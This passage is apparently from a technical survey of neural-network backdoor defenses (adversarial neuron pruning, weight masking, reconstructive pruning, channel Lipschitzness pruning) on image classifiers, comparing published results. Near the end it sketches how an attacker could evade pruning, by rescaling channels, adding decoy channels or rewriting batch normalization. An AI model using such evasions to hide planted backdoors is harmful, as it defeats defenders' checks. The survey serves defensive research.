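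For the dormant neuron above, the worst-case sum is 0.2 × (m + 0.4) − 0.18, which is 0.10 when the mask m is 1 and zero when it is 0.5. Lowering the mask to 0.5 therefore keeps the neuron's output at zero under the worst perturbation. The ordinary loss on this image doesn't change, because the neuron's normal output was already zero. Clean images with larger weighted inputs would push the mask even lower.

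ANP is less likely to lower the mask of a neuron that helps classify clean images, but the outcome depends on α. Suppose that lowering the mask would raise the ordinary loss by 0.3 and reduce the worst-case loss by 0.1. With α at 0.2, the value Wu and Wang used, the objective would change by 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.02. ANP would lower the mask, even though the ordinary loss would rise by more than the worst-case loss would fall. With α at 0.5, the objective would rise by 0.10, so ANP would not lower the mask.

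ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, which is why a few hundred images can be enough to learn the masks.

### The algorithm

Finding the exact worst perturbation for every setting of the masks would take far too long, so ANP approximates it. With Wu and Wang's main settings, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Take a batch of 128 clean images, and draw a random δ and ξ between −0.4 and 0.4 for each neuron.
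3. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to each δ and ξ, and move each one by 0.4 in the direction that increases the loss. Clip any value that leaves the allowed range. A δ that starts at 0.1 and moves up would reach 0.5, so it becomes 0.4, while one that starts at −0.3 becomes 0.1.
4. Hold these perturbations fixed and take one gradient step on the masks to reduce the objective. Clip the masks to between 0 and 1.
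5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 2,000 iterations. Then delete the neurons whose masks are below 0.2 and set all the other masks back to 1.

The remaining weights keep their original values, and no fine-tuning follows. The final mask serves as the suspicion score, with low values being suspicious.

Wu and Wang also optimized masks without any perturbations, by setting α to 1. No masks came close to zero, and the ASR stayed high throughout. Deleting the lowest-ranked 5 percent of neurons still removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell significantly as more were deleted, whereas it stayed relatively high when the masks were optimized with perturbations.

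The right budget depends on the network. A budget of 0.4 prevented ANP from converging on MobileNet-V2, a compact image network, so Wu and Wang used 0.2. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), which tested ANP on small modules added to models that process images and text, used a budget of 0.012 and a cutoff of 0.5.

### Adapting to batch normalization

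Batch normalization can cancel the perturbations. If a neuron's weights and bias both grow by 40 percent, its raw output x grows by 40 percent too, and so do the batch's mean μ and standard deviation σ. The normalized value (x − μ) / σ stays the same, and nothing changes in later layers. (This applies when μ and σ come from the current batch. If the network used its stored averages, the change would get through.)

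ANP therefore perturbs the scale γ and the shift β that batch normalization applies after this step. They become (1 + δ)γ and (1 + ξ)β, and the mask multiplies γ instead of the weights. Pruning a neuron then sets γ to zero but leaves β unchanged, so the channel outputs the same constant for every image. Wu and Wang keep biases in general because removing them could further reduce clean accuracy.

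### The original results

Wu and Wang tested ANP against six attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, using 500 clean images. The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, both in percent and averaged over five runs.

| Attack | No defense | Fine-pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.73 / 99.97 | 92.18 / 5.34 | 90.20 / 0.45 |
| Blend | 94.82 / 100.00 | 92.40 / 65.39 | 93.44 / 0.46 |
| Input-aware, one target | 93.89 / 98.49 | 91.57 / 20.73 | 92.62 / 0.88 |
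| Input-aware, all-to-all | 94.10 / 92.88 | 92.28 / 32.36 | 92.79 / 0.86 |
| Label-consistent | 93.78 / 99.94 | 91.91 / 3.40 | 92.67 / 3.98 |
| SIG | 93.64 / 94.26 | 91.64 / 0.32 | 93.40 / 0.28 |

On average, ANP lowered the ASR by 96.44 points and clean accuracy by 1.47 points. Fine-pruning lowered them by 76.33 and 2.00 points. ANP lost the most clean accuracy, 3.53 points, against BadNets, which has the simplest trigger of the six attacks.

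ANP's results also depended on the type of layer it pruned. In a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, deleting two neurons in the second convolutional layer reduced the ASR from 99.99 to 0.43 percent and barely affected clean accuracy. When Wu and Wang restricted ANP to the fully connected layer, it deleted 150 neurons and lowered clean accuracy by almost seven points, but the ASR was still 4.42 percent. They suggest that the neurons most closely tied to a simple trigger tend to be in the early layers. In a network with only fully connected layers, ANP deleted 560 of 2,000 neurons to bring the ASR below 2 percent, which lowered clean accuracy by about four points.

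### Failure on all-to-all BadNets

Zheng and colleagues tested ANP on the all-to-all version of BadNets, also with ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and 500 clean images. ANP left most of the backdoor in place, lowering the ASR only from 93.89 to 86.22 percent. It also deleted neurons that the network needed, which lowered clean accuracy from 94.60 to 90.29 percent.

Later tests of ANP against all-to-all attacks had mixed results. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports one failure and one success. ANP removed the backdoor in tests by Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, and by Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*. GTSRB, in the table, is a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes.

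| All-to-all attack | Tested in or by | Clean accuracy, before → after | ASR, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Zheng and colleagues | 94.60% → 90.29% | 93.89% → 86.22% |
| BadNets, GTSRB, VGG19 | *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* | 97.59% → 98.06% | 93.29% → 86.56% |
| BadNets, CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* | 92.54% → 91.93% | 65.85% → 1.45% |
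| BadNets, ResNet-18 | Pang and colleagues | 91.8% → 84.7% | 90.0% → 2.8% |
| Square patch, GTSRB, ResNet-18 | Chai and Chen | 98.59% → 98.50% | 96.88% → 2.32% |

An all-to-all attack is therefore not enough by itself to defeat ANP. A shortage of clean data doesn't explain the failures either, because Chai and Chen's success and Wu and Wang's success against the all-to-all input-aware attack also used 500 images.

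Another possible reason is that the backdoor shares neurons with clean classification. An all-to-all backdoor gives each image the label of the class after its true one, so unlike a single-target backdoor, it has to identify the true class first. That requires some of the features that clean classification uses, which the first term of ANP's objective protects. But EP and BNP both removed the same backdoor from the network that Zheng and colleagues attacked, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and BNP used only clean images. The network therefore had neurons that could be pruned safely, and at least in this case the difficulty was finding them.

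The all-to-all design might make the backdoor neurons harder for ANP to find. When an attack has a single target, activating one backdoor neuron can push nearly every clean image toward the same wrong label, which gives the search a strong, consistent signal. An attack with ten targets has to push each class toward a different label, which may depend on several neurons acting together. This is a conjecture, and it does not yet explain why the search succeeded against other all-to-all attacks.

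The settings may also have contributed. Pang and colleagues' network lost about seven points of clean accuracy, compared with four for Zheng and colleagues' network, so harsher pruning might have removed the backdoor from the second network too. The failure on GTSRB looks different because clean accuracy rose slightly, which suggests that ANP deleted few neurons that mattered to either task.

ANP can also fail when there is only one target class. On Tiny-ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues found that WaNet's ASR was still 86.98 percent after ANP, while clean accuracy fell from 61.47 to 54.82 percent.

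### Does sensitivity indicate a backdoor?

Neurons used for clean classification can also be sensitive. If a neuron helps distinguish cats from dogs, changing its weights by 40 percent could change the labels of many images near the boundary. Wu and Wang's clean network also made errors under perturbation, though fewer than the backdoored ones. They noticed that after 2,000 iterations, ANP had to delete about 1 percent more of the neurons to lower the ASR than it did after fewer iterations. They suspected that some sensitive neurons unrelated to the backdoor received low masks late in the process.

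Wu and Wang also tested ANP against Blend with ten smaller gradient steps instead of one, which better approximates the worst perturbation. With a budget of 0.1, the ASR after pruning dropped from 65.19 to 0.90 percent. With a budget of 0.4, it rose from 0.46 to 31.34 percent, although ANP deleted 296 neurons instead of 233. This is stronger evidence that other neurons can be sensitive too, since a more thorough search should not have made the ranking worse if only backdoor neurons were sensitive. Wu and Wang concluded that under a large budget too many neurons become sensitive for ANP to identify the ones that carry the backdoor.

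The most direct test is to run ANP on networks that have no backdoor. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained pairs of networks with the same settings and random seed. One network in each pair had a backdoor, and the other, its "twin", had at most ten poisoned images in its training data and an ASR below 5 percent. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, ANP lowered the twins' clean accuracy by an average of 2.49 points across 11 pairs (95 percent confidence interval 0.39 to 4.60). The backdoored networks lost about 6.5 points. ANP must have deleted neurons that contributed to the twins' clean accuracy.

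These figures also make ANP look better than it would in practice, because BackdoorBench's code chose the pruning threshold using the ASR on test images, which a real defender cannot measure. The twins lost 6.44 points of accuracy when Xu and colleagues chose the threshold without using the ASR. They warn against attributing the difference between a backdoored network's accuracy loss and its twin's to the removal of the backdoor, since the two networks started with different accuracies.

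ANP has occasionally caused large losses in clean accuracy. In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023), which introduced RNP, ANP removed a SIG backdoor from a traffic sign network but reduced its clean accuracy from 96.33 to 22.89 percent. On EfficientNet-B0, a compact network like MobileNet-V2, it removed BadNets but reduced clean accuracy from 76.74 to 34.31 percent. A smaller budget might have prevented some of this loss, as it did for MobileNet-V2.

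Sensitivity is therefore evidence of a backdoor, since it distinguishes backdoored networks from clean ones and often helps locate the neurons responsible, but it is not specific enough to show that any particular neuron carries the backdoor.

### Adversarial weight masking

Chai and Chen tested ANP with little clean data. With enough images, perturbing the neurons of a BadNets network made it predict the target class far more often than the other classes. With only ten images, the predictions were spread fairly evenly over the classes, so the perturbations no longer revealed the backdoor. ANP also greatly reduced clean accuracy in a small network with six convolutional layers. They attribute this to the deletion of whole channels, each of which may carry information needed to classify clean images.

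Their alternative, adversarial weight masking (AWM), gives every individual weight its own mask. The masks can keep any value between 0 and 1, so there is no final cutoff to choose. AWM also perturbs the images instead of the neurons. It searches for one pattern Δ that causes the most errors when added to all the clean images, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger. The masks m then minimize

a · L(x; m) + b · max L(x + Δ; m) + c · ‖m‖₁

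L(x; m) is the masked network's loss on the clean images x. The maximum is over patterns whose pixel changes add up to at most a fixed limit. The last term, the sum of all the masks, pushes unneeded weights toward zero. The defender chooses a, b and c.

Chai and Chen tested AWM on ResNet-18 with one CIFAR-10 image per class, flipping and cropping the images to add variety. They count a backdoor as removed if the ASR is near 10 percent, the chance rate for ten classes. Across five attacks, AWM brought the ASR to between 8.66 and 10.68 percent, while ANP left it between 13.88 and 76.16 percent. AWM also kept more clean accuracy than ANP against every attack, but the networks still lost 10 to 18 points.

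Much of the improvement came from masking weights instead of neurons. In the BadNets test with ten images, this change alone raised clean accuracy after the defense from 53.26 to 73.34 percent and lowered the ASR from 34.38 to 10.16 percent. Searching for a trigger raised clean accuracy further, to 80.38 percent, but the penalty on the masks lowered it to 76.46 percent.

More clean data did not always make ANP effective. Even with 5,000 clean images, ANP left an ASR of 38.48 percent on ResNet-18 against an attack that uses a watermark as its trigger, compared with 12.92 percent for AWM.

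## RNP: neurons exposed by unlearning and recovery

Li, Lyu and colleagues introduced reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*. RNP first trains the network to misclassify clean images until it has lost nearly all its accuracy. This disturbs the network far more than ANP does, since ANP changes each neuron's weights within a fixed budget. RNP then finds which neurons it has to turn down to restore accuracy, and deletes them from the original network. Like ANP, it needs only a few hundred clean images.

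### The procedure

RNP begins by unlearning the ordinary task. Training normally adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss, and unlearning adjusts them to raise it:

max L(θ)

L is the average cross-entropy on the defense data, and every weight in the network can change. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so RNP stops raising the loss when clean accuracy is close to chance, which is 10 percent for CIFAR-10. In the code released with the paper, the default cutoff is 20 percent accuracy, with at most 20 passes through the images.

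The second step is recovery. RNP freezes the unlearned weights, written θ̂, and gives each filter a mask value m between 0 and 1. It then looks for the masks that best restore accuracy on the same images:

min L(m ⊙ θ̂)

As in ANP, a low mask marks a filter as suspicious.

Finally, RNP discards the unlearned network, returns to the original weights θ and deletes the filters whose masks are below the pruning threshold. The repaired model therefore loses clean accuracy only from the deleted filters, not from unlearning. BackdoorBench's RNP program performs these steps in the same order.

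Take a network with two filters. Filter A recognizes frogs and adds to the score for "frog", while filter B responds to the white square and adds to the score for "airplane". On a clean photograph of a frog, A contributes 4 and B contributes 0, so the network answers "frog". Suppose that unlearning changes these contributions to 2 and 5. The network now answers "airplane", with a loss of log(1 + e³), or about 3.05. During recovery, the loss is

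log(1 + e^(5m_B − 2m_A))

It is lowest, at about 0.13, when A's mask is 1 and B's mask is 0. RNP then deletes B from the original network, in which A still contributes 4.

### Why the two steps work at different levels

Unlearning changes individual weights, but recovery can only scale down whole filters. Li and colleagues call these the neuron level and the filter level, so their "neuron" is smaller than what this report calls a neuron. In ResNet-18, unlearning can change millions of weights, while recovery can adjust only a few thousand masks.

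If recovery could also change individual weights, it could undo the unlearning. In the example, it could return A's contribution to 4 and B's to 0. This would restore the original network, including its backdoor, and nothing would distinguish B from A.

Using masks that can only turn filters down in both steps would cause a different problem. Unlearning could make the network fail on frogs by switching off A, and recovery would switch A on again. B contributes nothing on clean images, so changing B's mask would not help either step. Recovery can single out B only if unlearning first makes it respond to clean images.

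Li and colleagues tested unlearning and recovery on individual weights and on whole filters, in all four combinations. Unlearning weights and recovering filters gave the best results.

### Why backdoor neurons receive low masks

Li and colleagues argue that unlearning removes the network's ability to classify ordinary images but leaves the backdoor in place. In their account, recovery then restores clean accuracy by repurposing the backdoor neurons for the ordinary task, and this change makes them identifiable.

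"Repurposing" does not describe the effect of the masks very well, because a mask between 0 and 1 can weaken a filter but cannot change the pattern it detects. In the example, accuracy returns during recovery because B stops interfering, not because B becomes a frog filter.

A simpler explanation is that unlearning makes the network predict the target label for nearly everything, and recovery suppresses whatever pushes it toward that label. A backdoor already links a few neurons to one wrong answer, so strengthening this link may be the easiest way to raise the loss on clean images. Similarly, when Wu and Wang perturbed backdoored networks, most of the errors were predictions of the target label.

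The RNP experiments support this explanation. Li and colleagues found that the unlearned network predicts the target label, which also helps identify the attacker's target. A CIFAR-10 network that labeled every image "airplane" would have an accuracy of exactly 10 percent, because a tenth of the images show airplanes. Li and colleagues also tried teaching the network incorrect labels instead of maximizing its loss, and this worked less well. We would expect this under the simpler explanation if the incorrect labels were spread over many classes, since they would not push the network toward any one of them.

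On this account, filters that recognize real airplanes are also at risk, because they too push the network toward "airplane". They are partly protected because about 50 of the 500 defense images show airplanes, and switching these filters off would raise the loss on those images. A filter that responds only to the trigger lacks this protection.

Activation measurements also conflict with the idea that unlearning mainly erases ordinary functions. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored PreAct-ResNet18. Unlearning on clean images raised the activations for triggered images and barely changed those for clean images. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) also reports that backdoor neurons become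 more active after unlearning. In one example, the weights of two neurons changed far more than the rest, scoring 23.2 and 12.4 on a measure that treats anything above 3.5 as an outlier.

A stronger response to triggered images cannot by itself explain why the network misclassifies clean images, which contain no trigger. Lin, Liu and colleagues suggest that the strengthened backdoor activations suppress the effect of the ordinary ones. Small changes in the clean activations could also have a large effect if the final classification layer gave those activations more weight. A neuron's average response can stay the same even if it starts responding to different images, so some ordinary functions may have been lost without changing the averages.

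Li and colleagues found that RNP also works against all-to-all attacks, which is harder to explain because these attacks have no single target label. The simpler explanation would have to be broadened to cover this result. Unlearning might strengthen any existing route to wrong answers, including one that moves each class to the next, and recovery would then suppress the filters that form this route. This is plausible, but the evidence is less direct than for attacks with one target.

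Dunnett and colleagues point out that the RNP paper illustrates its claims about the unlearned network with a set of feature maps but does not validate them across diverse settings. If the backdoor is not the easiest way to produce errors, unlearning may strengthen ordinary neurons instead, and recovery would then give those neurons low mask values. The same could happen in a network with no backdoor, since unlearning would still have to produce errors.

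### The original comparison with ANP

Li and colleagues tested RNP and ANP against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, using 500 clean images. The average ASR was 5.03 percent after RNP and 14.25 percent after ANP, and the average clean accuracy was 92.18 percent after RNP and 90.64 percent after ANP.

The largest reported gap was for feature collision, which makes poisoned images resemble another class in the network's internal features. Its ASR was 1.80 percent after RNP and 74.75 percent after ANP. (The original attack has no reusable trigger, so these percentages presumably come from an adapted version.)

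This one attack accounts for much of the difference between the averages. Over the other 11 attacks, the average ASR is about 5.3 percent for RNP and 8.8 percent for ANP, which reduces RNP's lead from 9.2 points to 3.4.

ANP achieved a lower ASR than RNP against three attacks:

- Dynamic, another name for the input-aware attack.
- Trojan, whose trigger is designed to activate chosen neurons strongly.
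- AWP, which plants a backdoor by making small changes to the weights of a trained network.

ANP may succeed against AWP because a search over small weight changes seems well suited to finding a backdoor that small weight changes are enough to plant. This reasoning doesn't extend to the other two attacks.

### Low poisoning rates, small networks and extra data

Li and colleagues report that RNP is weaker at low poisoning rates and on lightweight architectures. Unlearning may be less likely to strengthen a backdoor learned from few examples, because such a backdoor may be a less convenient way to produce errors. Lightweight networks have fewer spare parameters, so a filter could be more likely to serve both the clean task and the backdoor, and a single mask cannot separate those two functions. ANP also had trouble with lightweight networks.

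When Li and colleagues gave RNP more clean images, clean accuracy after the defense fell from nearly 90 percent to below 30 percent for two attacks. This is a more surprising weakness, because more data should make it easier to tell which filters the network needs.

The number of training steps might explain this. With a batch size of 128, twenty passes take 80 steps on 500 images and 800 steps on 5,000. Recovery then has ten times as many steps in which to lower the masks, so more of them may fall below a fixed threshold. Unlearning could also overshoot if the program checks accuracy only at the end of each pass. A defender could test this explanation by using more images while keeping the number of steps constant.

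### Later tests

Other researchers have had much more trouble with RNP. Lin, Liu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 clean images, or 5 percent of the training set, as did Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. The table shows the five attacks that appear in both papers. Before the defense, the ASR was at least 89 percent in every network.

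| Attack | Clean accuracy, before → after (Lin, Liu and colleagues) | ASR after | Clean accuracy, before → after (Iwahana and colleagues) | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32% → 89.81% | 24.97% | 93.81% → 93.17% | 6.90% |
| Blend | 93.47% → 88.76% | 79.74% | 93.29% → 93.43% | 89.07% |
| Input-aware | 90.67% → 90.52% | 1.84% | 93.57% → 93.57% | 1.27% |
| Trojan | 93.42% → 90.89% | 3.59% | 94.00% → 93.97% | 99.93% |
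| WaNet | 91.25% → 90.43% | 0.96% | 93.41% → 93.40% | 87.78% |

The results agree for the input-aware attack, which RNP removed with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and for Blend, which it mostly left in place. They are almost opposite for Trojan and WaNet. Iwahana and colleagues' ASR of 99.93 percent for Trojan also conflicts with the original paper. The 12 ASRs in that paper averaged 5.03 percent, so they added up to about 60, and no single one can have been as high as 99.93.

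Where RNP failed in Iwahana and colleagues' tests, clean accuracy hardly changed. RNP probably deleted few neurons that mattered to either the clean task or the backdoor, which would happen if the pruning threshold was too low for those networks. The released code tries thresholds in steps of 0.05, but the defender cannot use the ASR to choose among them. The SIG attack was an even clearer example in Lin, Liu and colleagues' tests, where RNP changed neither the clean accuracy of 84.48 percent nor the ASR of 98.27 percent. ANP lowered the ASR of the same attack to 36.43 percent.

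On Tiny-ImageNet, RNP often lowered clean accuracy sharply. Lin, Liu and colleagues found that it reduced the ASR of BadNets to zero but lowered clean accuracy from 56.23 to 21.91 percent. Against the input-aware attack, clean accuracy fell from 57.45 to 15.57 percent. They considered these losses unacceptable. But when Iwahana and colleagues tested RNP against BadNets on the same dataset, it reduced the ASR to 0.09 percent and clean accuracy fell only from 61.98 to 61.19 percent. The two groups used slightly different versions of ResNet-18, and their settings may have differed too. The loss of clean accuracy on this dataset therefore depends on more than the type of trigger.

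The comparison with ANP is just as unsettled. Each cell below gives average clean accuracy, then average ASR, in percent, over all the attacks in that test.

| Test | No defense | ANP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Lin, Liu and colleagues | 91.34 / 97.29 | 91.02 / 36.53 | 88.99 / 29.28 |
| CIFAR-10, Iwahana and colleagues | 93.73 / 99.71 | 89.88 / 49.34 | 93.56 / 62.65 |
| GTSRB, Iwahana and colleagues | 94.23 / 98.95 | 84.20 / 59.39 | 87.60 / 14.45 |
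| Tiny-ImageNet, Iwahana and colleagues | 62.16 / 99.82 | 36.88 / 80.92 | 53.77 / 11.24 |

RNP did better than ANP on both measures for GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, each method did better on one measure, but which one differs between the two papers. Both papers introduce their own defenses, so neither research team had much reason to find the best settings for RNP.

Dunnett and colleagues, who were not promoting a rival method, ran RNP with its original code and settings. In their benchmark, RNP preserved clean accuracy well but left a high median ASR, and ANP consistently outperformed it. Similarly, Iwahana and colleagues found that RNP was more likely to prune too little than too much on CIFAR-10.

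The masks may also be a poor guide to which neurons carry the backdoor. Lin, Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by their RNP masks and by how much their weights changed during unlearning. They compared both rankings with the neurons whose activations changed most when they added the trigger to an image. At every pruning proportion they tested, the ranking by weight change identified more of these neurons than the ranking by mask. This does not prove that the masks select the wrong neurons, because a neuron can react to the trigger without carrying the backdoor. But it suggests that unlearning exposes information about the backdoor that the recovery step does not use.

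## CLP: neurons whose weights make them oversensitive to inputs

Channel Lipschitzness based pruning (CLP) uses only the network's weights, so a defender with no clean images can still use it. EP, ANP and RNP all run images through the network. Zheng, Tang and colleagues introduced CLP in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022), the same year they introduced EP. They reasoned that because a trigger is a small change to an image with a large effect on the network's output, the channels that detect it should react strongly to small changes. CLP deletes the channels whose weights allow the strongest reactions.

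### Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. The function 3x has a constant of 3, because moving x by 1 moves the output by 3. ReLU has a constant of 1, because its output never moves further than its input. Formally, the Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest number L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

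for all inputs x and x′. The double bars stand for ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias. The bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant depends only on W. It equals the spectral norm of W, written spec(W) here, which is the greatest length W can give to an input of length 1.

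A neuron with two inputs and weights 3 and 4 has a spectral norm of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the inputs change by 0.6 and 0.8, the output changes by 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If they change by 0.8 and −0.6, the output changes by 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, even though both input changes have length 1. A large spectral norm means that some small input change would change the neuron's output a lot, but the trigger may not produce that input change.

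### From the network to a single channel

When layers follow one another, each can magnify a change by at most its own spectral norm, and ReLU adds nothing. Two layers with norms of 2 and 3 can together magnify a change by at most 6. For channel k in layer l, this gives

constant of channel k ≤ spec(wₖ) × spec(W₁) × spec(W₂) × … × spec(Wₗ₋₁)

where wₖ stands for the channel's own weights and W₁ to Wₗ₋₁ are the weights of the earlier layers. Every channel in a layer receives the same input, so the product over the earlier layers is the same for all of them. If it is 40, and two channels have norms of 1 and 5, their bounds are 40 and 200. The second is five times the first whatever the product is. CLP therefore leaves the product out and uses spec(wₖ) as its suspicion score. ResNet-18 also has shortcuts that skip some layers, which changes the product, but the channels in a layer still share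 it.

The bound is loose, because the change one layer magnifies most is rarely the one the next layer magnifies most. Seventeen layers with a norm of 2 each would give a bound of 131,072. The shared product cancels out when CLP compares two bounds, but the true constants may still rank the channels differently. The example neuron would never reach its factor of 5 if the earlier layers could only push its two inputs in opposite directions. *BAN* (2024), which uses noise on neurons to detect backdoors, makes the related criticism that the theory concerns the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, and that the CLP paper does not thoroughly discuss how the constants of single channels relate to it.

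### Convolution and batch normalization

A convolutional filter is also a linear function, but its full matrix is very large. In a layer that reads 64 maps of 32 by 32 numbers, one output channel turns 65,536 numbers into 1,024, so the matrix has about 67 million entries. The filter itself has only 576 weights, nine for each input channel. CLP arranges these weights in a 64-by-9 matrix and takes its spectral norm. Earlier researchers had used the same shortcut, and Zheng and colleagues found that it gave acceptable results.

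The shortcut can give the same score to two filters that differ in sensitivity. Suppose two 3 by 3 filters each read a single input map. One has a weight of 1 in the middle and eight zeros, and the other has nine weights of 1/3. Both get a score of 1. But if every number in the input map rises by 1, the first filter's output rises by 1 and the second's by 3, except at the edges. The second filter's true constant is almost 3, so its score is no longer an upper bound. For 3 by 3 filters, the score can be too low by a factor of at most three.

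After training, batch normalization is also linear, because it multiplies each channel by γ/σ and adds a constant. CLP treats it and the convolution before it as one layer, so a filter with a norm of 2, a γ of 1.5 and a σ of 0.5 gets a score of 2 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 6. This relies on the order of the layers, so the developer rkteddy tells users on the page for the released code, *Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, to adapt the code for other designs, such as PreAct ResNet or VGG.

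The rewrite of batch normalization that defeats BNP leaves γ/σ unchanged, so it does not affect CLP. An attacker could instead divide a channel's output by ten and multiply the next layer's weights for that channel by ten. This leaves the network's outputs the same but reduces the channel's CLP score to a tenth. It also raises the scores of the next-layer channels that take this channel as input, so the attacker would have to make sure that none of them became an outlier.

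### Sensitivity to inputs and sensitivity to weights

ANP and CLP both look for sensitive neurons. ANP changes a neuron's weights and checks how much the network's errors on clean images increase, while CLP calculates how far the neuron's output could move if its input changed. Zheng and colleagues argue that CLP's measure is closer to the essence of a backdoor attack, since at test time the attacker changes the input, not the weights.

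CLP's measure ignores two things that ANP's takes into account, the first of which is the bias. The dormant neuron in the ANP example had a bias of −0.3, and a 40 percent change was enough to make it fire. With a bias of −30 it would hardly ever fire, and ANP would have no reason to delete it, but its CLP score would be the same.

CLP also doesn't account for anything that happens after the channel. If later layers give a channel's output almost no weight, perturbing that channel does little damage, so ANP doesn't prune it. CLP may prune it, which would be harmless. Pruning a channel that magnifies a faint detail the network needs to tell cats from dogs would be worse. The first term of ANP's objective gives such channels some protection, but CLP has no equivalent because it uses no clean images.

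### Trigger-activated change

To check whether sensitive channels are the ones that respond to the trigger, Zheng and colleagues defined trigger-activated change (TAC). For channel k it is

TAC(k) = average over test images x of ‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(δ(x))‖

where Fₖ(x) is the channel's output map for image x, and δ(x) is the same image with the trigger. A channel that ignores the trigger has a TAC of zero. Like α(k), TAC requires the trigger, so Iwahana and colleagues call it an "oracle metric". A high TAC shows that a channel reacts to the trigger, but not that deleting the channel would weaken the backdoor.

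Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 and plotted TAC against the CLP bound for the channels in 20 layers. They describe the correlation as strong but give no coefficient. In some layers, a few channels had an extremely high TAC, and most of these also had an abnormally high bound. This supports the method, but the evidence comes from one network and one attack. Iwahana and colleagues argue that the scores of existing pruning methods, including CLP's, often agree poorly with TAC.

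*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of measurements, covering ten attacks and four datasets. The table gives some of the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. BppAttack slightly reduces the number of colors in the image. Grond is a clean-label attack designed to leave little trace in the weights, and DFBA writes a backdoor directly into one channel per layer without training data.

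| Network | ASR | Largest CLP bound in any layer | Largest TAC in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | 6.09 | – |
| BadNets | 100% | 6.59 | 3.90 |
| Blend | 99.8% | 6.49 | 3.05 |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 6.33 | 10.7 |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 9.42 | 8.50 |
| Grond | 92.9% | 3.60 | 2.43 |
| DFBA | 100% | 17.8 | 413 |

The clean network's largest bound is almost as high as those of the BadNets, Blend and WaNet networks. When the attacker poisoned only 0.3 percent of the images, the Blend network's largest bound was 5.76, lower than the clean network's, although the ASR was still 94.8 percent. Ordinary training evidently produces channels with large weights too, and no fixed limit on the bound could separate these backdoored networks from the clean one. However, CLP compares channels only within a layer, so a backdoor channel could still have an unusually high bound for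 its layer without having the highest in the network.

The bound and TAC can also rank attacks differently. WaNet has a lower bound than BadNets but almost three times the TAC. Tajalli and colleagues point out that a channel with a high bound may not respond to the trigger. To find channels that are high on both, they propose multiplying a channel's bound by its response to the trigger, relative to the response in a clean network. Researchers can use this product to study known attacks, but computing it requires the trigger.

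Their data gives some support to the idea behind CLP. If a fainter trigger has to be magnified more, attacks that change the image less should leave larger traces inside the network. On average they did, but the correlation was weak (−0.28 within each dataset).

### The cutoff and its hidden limit

The complete procedure is short:

1. Merge each convolution with the batch normalization that follows it.
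2. Calculate the spectral norm of each channel's reshaped weights.
3. In each layer, calculate the mean and standard deviation of these scores.
4. Delete every channel whose score is more than u standard deviations above its layer's mean.

Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny-ImageNet. The best value depends on the network, and a defender without data cannot measure it.

This is the same kind of cutoff as EP's, and it has the same weakness when many channels carry the backdoor. Suppose m of a layer's K channels are equally extreme, scoring d more than the others, which are all identical. The layer's mean lies d · m/K above the ordinary score, so the extreme channels are d · (K − m)/K above the mean. The standard deviation is d · √(m(K − m))/K. Dividing one by the other gives the number of standard deviations by which the extreme channels exceed the mean:

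z = √((K − m) / m)

The difference d cancels out, so making the backdoor channels more extreme does not make them easier to catch. In a layer of 64 channels, six extreme channels each have a z of 3.11, and CLP deletes them all when u is 3. With seven, z falls to 2.85 and CLP deletes none. When u is 5, CLP can delete two extreme channels but not three. Any variation among the ordinary channels increases the standard deviation and lowers these limits further.

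One very large score can also raise the cutoff so much that CLP misses smaller outliers. Suppose 61 channels score 1, two backdoor channels score 3, and one channel scores 21. The cutoff is then about 8.9, so CLP deletes only the channel that scores 21, which an attacker could have added as a decoy. Running CLP again would catch the two backdoor channels, because the decoy no longer inflates the standard deviation. A second run would not help against seven equal channels, since the first run would have deleted nothing.

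### The original results

Zheng and colleagues tested CLP on ResNet-18 against seven attacks on each dataset, with 10 percent of the training images poisoned. ANP used 500 clean images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, while CLP used none. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defense | CIFAR-10, ANP | CIFAR-10, CLP | Tiny-ImageNet, no defense | Tiny-ImageNet, ANP | Tiny-ImageNet, CLP |
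|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
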